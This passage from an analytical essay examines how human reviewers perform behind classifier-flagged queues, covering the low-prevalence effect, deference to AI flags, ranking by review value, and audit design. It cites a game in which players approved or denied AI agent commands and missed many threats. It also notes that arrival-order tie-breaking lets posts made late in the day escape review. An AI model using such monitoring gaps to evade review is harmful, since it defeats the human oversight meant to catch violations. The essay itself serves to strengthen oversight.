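$$h=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}-b\right),\qquad \text{false alarm rate}=\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2}-b\right).$$

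With $d'=2$ and no reluctance, a reviewer catches 84% of violations and wrongly upholds 16% of harmless cases. If reluctance rises to 0.8, the catch rate falls to 58% and false alarms to 4%, although the reviewer can tell violations from harmless cases as well as before.

Rare targets cause this kind of shift. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target that was either rare or present about half the time. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to see it did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, since the larger studies found smaller shifts. Telling people after every image whether they had been right made them even more reluctant, presumably because the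 feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. Inattention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered during such a search.

The share of violations in a reviewer's queue equals the classifier's precision. In the six-score example, 84.5% of the cases in the queue are violations at a threshold of 0.95, but only 45.8% at 0.70 and 19.5% at 0.30. Lowering the threshold therefore adds work and also leads reviewers to expect harmless cases. Alex Wauters's game, described in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026), gives a rough idea of the other extreme. Players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure, and about 34% of the commands were threats. The average player missed one in three threats, whereas Anthropic's testers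 missed six in seven. But the players knew they were looking for threats, which may explain more of the difference than prevalence does.

None of these experiments varied the threshold of a classifier that sent items to human reviewers, and most of the laboratory work used images, so it is still an inference that higher precision helps people who review posts or commands. Any operator who can change the threshold could test this.

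Adding reviewers does not reliably help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed judgments by students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Majority voting amplifies the typical voter's tendency, which here was to miss cancerous cells.

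Two other remedies worked better. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues varied the share of cancerous cells among the images with known answers, which the platform mixes in to give feedback, while keeping the share among the unlabelled images at 20%. Raising the share among the known images to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. They also asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no. When both sets of images had 20% cancerous cells, combining nine yes-or-no answers per image missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Combining nine probabilities and recalibrating them against the known images missed about 9%, with false alarms around 3%. Recalibration can therefore move a crowd's threshold after people have answered, much as it does for a model.

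Planting known violations in the queue may also help reviewers catch real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Mixing 50 displays with a known target into every 250 real ones raised detection with almost no extra false alarms. Airport scanners similarly project fictitious weapons into luggage images, mainly to train and monitor the screeners. But when people searched for two different letters, detection of each improved in line with how often it appeared among the planted targets, so planted spam would do little for the detection of threats. Planting is also not always the best use of reviewers' time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

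### When reviewers follow the flag

Reviewers who work from a queue of flagged cases also know what the classifier concluded. If they defer to that conclusion, higher precision could make them less critical, because the flags are usually right.

The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists. Patterson and Kunar (2024) note in *The message matters* that computer aids for mammograms increase both misses and false alarms when the software fails.

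How much people defer to AI advice varies with the people and the task. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nursing staff, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice.

In a moderation queue, deference would mostly harm precision. If reviewers confirm 90% of the true violations flagged at a threshold of 0.95 but also uphold half of the 62 wrong flags, precision rises only from 84.5% to 91%, and they miss 34 violations. Automatic removal would have caught those 34 without any reviewers. Hiding the score and mixing some unflagged posts into the queue would give reviewers less to defer to.

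### Spending a fixed number of reviews

When capacity is fixed, the operator also has to decide which cases deserve a review. The obvious answer is the ones most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this wastes reviews on errors that a reviewer cannot easily fix. They rank each case by

$$\text{review value}=\frac{\text{probability of error}\times\text{fixability}\times\text{impact}}{\text{cost of review}}.$$

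An answer that is 50% likely to contain a wrong number goes to review before one that is 90% likely to overstate the scope of its evidence. In the paper's ratings, the scope error has twice the impact, but its fixability is only 0.09 because the evidence doesn't determine a single correct wording. The wrong number has a fixability of 1 because a reviewer can copy the right one from the source. Multiplying probability, relative impact and fixability gives a review value of 0.50 for the wrong number and 0.16 for the scope error.

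Park and colleagues tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. The reviewer saw almost the same number of wrong answers whether answers were ranked by risk or by review value, and both numbers were close to the maximum of 144. But review fixed about 43 of the 360 wrong answers under the risk ranking, compared with 102 under the value ranking.

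No people took part. The researchers planted the errors and used fixed rules to decide which ones counted as repaired. The advantage also depends heavily on the ratings, since raising the two factors behind fixability by 0.2 each erased it. More troubling for a safety application, the value ranking left more harm unreviewed when errors were weighted by severity (67% against 55%), and none of the overstated scopes reached a reviewer. An operator who adopts this ranking should probably reserve some capacity for severe cases that are hard to resolve.

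The same principle applies to moderation, where fixability is the chance that a reviewer reaches the right decision. If reviewers catch 90% of violations in their own language but only 30% in a dialect they understand poorly, reviewing a post in their own language with a score of 0.5 prevents more expected misses (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45) than reviewing one in the dialect with a score of 0.8 (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24). It would be better to send the post in the dialect to a reviewer who understands it well.

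### A fixed threshold or a ranked queue

A fixed threshold applies the same standard every day, but the workload varies with the number of posts. Ranking the posts and reviewing from the top until the team reaches capacity keeps the workload constant and lets the standard vary instead. The table compares the two methods for a team that can review 500 posts. It uses the proportions from the six-score example and ignores reviewers' errors.

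| Posts that day | Reviews needed at 0.95 | Recall if all are done | Where a queue of 500 ends | Recall of the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 200 | 67.6% | after the group at 0.70 | 91.6% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 67.6% | halfway through the group at 0.90 | 75.6% |
| 20,000 | 800 | 67.6% | halfway through the group at 0.95 | 43.6% |

The queue uses the whole team every day, but its recall falls by more than half from the quiet day to the busy one, though nobody decided that it should. To promise a level of recall, a team has to set a threshold and have enough staff for the busy days.

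When posts in the queue share a score, their order is arbitrary. On the busy day, 600 posts share a score of 0.95 and reviewers reach 300 of them. If the software lists ties by time of arrival and the team starts afresh each morning, posts from late in the day may never be reviewed, and a user who notices could avoid review by posting in the evening. Choosing at random within the tied group would remove this pattern. With so many ties, the ranking also adds little recall. Picking 500 of the 800 flagged posts at random would give an average recall of 42.3%, compared with 43.6% for the queue.

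Measuring performance only on the cases the system keeps can hide whether the review queue works. Chhetri and colleagues ranked 718 crash records by calibrated confidence and withheld the least certain 20% for human review. Performance on the remaining records improved, but the 144 withheld records included 16 of the 73 fatal or severe crashes, about as many as a random fifth would contain. Since the researchers assigned no outcomes to those 144, the experiment doesn't show whether review would have improved results across all 718 records.

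### A cut-off set by judgement

Many operators set the confidence cut-off at a round number that sounds cautious. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) built an inspection system that uses an image classifier to sort steel surfaces into six kinds of defect and sends every case with a confidence below 0.90 to a person. They chose this cut-off during development without a systematic search. The system sent 237 of 270 test images (87.78%) to people.

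| Confidence | Images | Errors | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 2 | Human review |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0 | Human review |
| 0.90 or above | 33 | 0 | Automatic |

The classifier was right on 268 of the 270 images, and both errors were among the 14 with the lowest confidence. A cut-off of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 reviews instead of 237. That cut-off comes from the same test results, so it would need confirming on new images. There is a case for reviewing more images, since accuracy fell to 88% on slightly degraded images and below 40% on badly degraded ones. But with 237 reviews, inspectors have to find one error in every 118 images, which is close to the conditions in which people miss rare targets.

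Coarse scores did not cause this, since the classifier's confidences were fine enough to place the cut-off almost anywhere. The researchers had not measured what a cut-off of 0.90 would do, and the classifier was underconfident, averaging 80% confidence on the middle group, where every answer was right. The same cut-off can produce very different reviewer workloads in two systems. In *Sem-Detect*, where confidence averaged 0.91 on correct answers and 0.72 on wrong ones, a cut-off of 0.80 left 79% of cases automatic.

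### How much exact control matters

One argument for putting control first is that oversight is accountable only if the operator can state which cases people see and change that when something goes wrong. If reviewers tire, the operator must be able to send them slightly fewer cases. Measuring how their catch rate depends on their load also requires deliberately varying the load. The inspection system is an example of what can go wrong when nobody checks the consequences of a threshold.

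The opposing argument rests on the product $r\,h$, the classifier's recall times the reviewers' catch rate. For the team of 500, splitting the tied group at 0.90 adds 8 points to the classifier's recall. This adds 7.2 points to the whole system's recall if reviewers catch 90% of the violations they see, but only 1.1 if they catch 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study. Improving the classifier also has a limited effect, because 400 reviews can find at most 400 of the 500 violations. If reviewers catch 70%, even a perfect ranking would add only 8.7 points at that load, while raising their catch rate to 90% would add 13.5.

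When reviewers have a low catch rate, improving their work is worth more effort than controlling the threshold exactly. An operator who has never measured the catch rate can't assume it is high. But random tie-breaking takes hardly any effort, so there is little reason to postpone it until the reviewers improve.

### What an operator should report

Four figures would let an outsider judge such a system, here with values from the six-score example at a threshold of 0.95:

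- The reachable operating points, with the precision, recall and number of reviews at each. The neighbours of the chosen point are 100 reviews at 19.6% recall and 600 at 83.6%.
- The largest tied group (75% of all cases, at 0.05) and the group at the cut-off (3%), along with the rule for ordering ties.
- The realised review load, meaning the reviews that people completed, next to the number of cases flagged. A gap between the two shows that the real cut-off lies somewhere else.
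- The result of a random audit of unflagged cases, with the sample size. Certifying a recall target takes far more labels, as an earlier section showed, but a small audit can reveal a large failure.

The audit also needs checking, because auditors who miss violations inflate the classifier's estimated recall. At this threshold, 9,600 cases go unflagged and 162 of them are violations, so a random sample of 600 unflagged cases contains about ten. If the auditors recognise only half of those, they report five, and the operator concludes that the classifier missed about 80 violations. Combined with the 304 violations that reviewers found among the flagged cases, this gives an estimated recall of 79%. The actual recall is 67.6% for the classifier and 60.8% for the whole system.

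Such a low catch rate is plausible, since fewer than 2% of the audited cases are violations. The operator can estimate the rate by planting known violations in the audit sample and measuring the share that auditors find, then divide the number of real violations they report by that share. The correction works only if the planted violations are about as hard to recognise as the ones the classifier misses, so obvious examples from the training manual are unsuitable.
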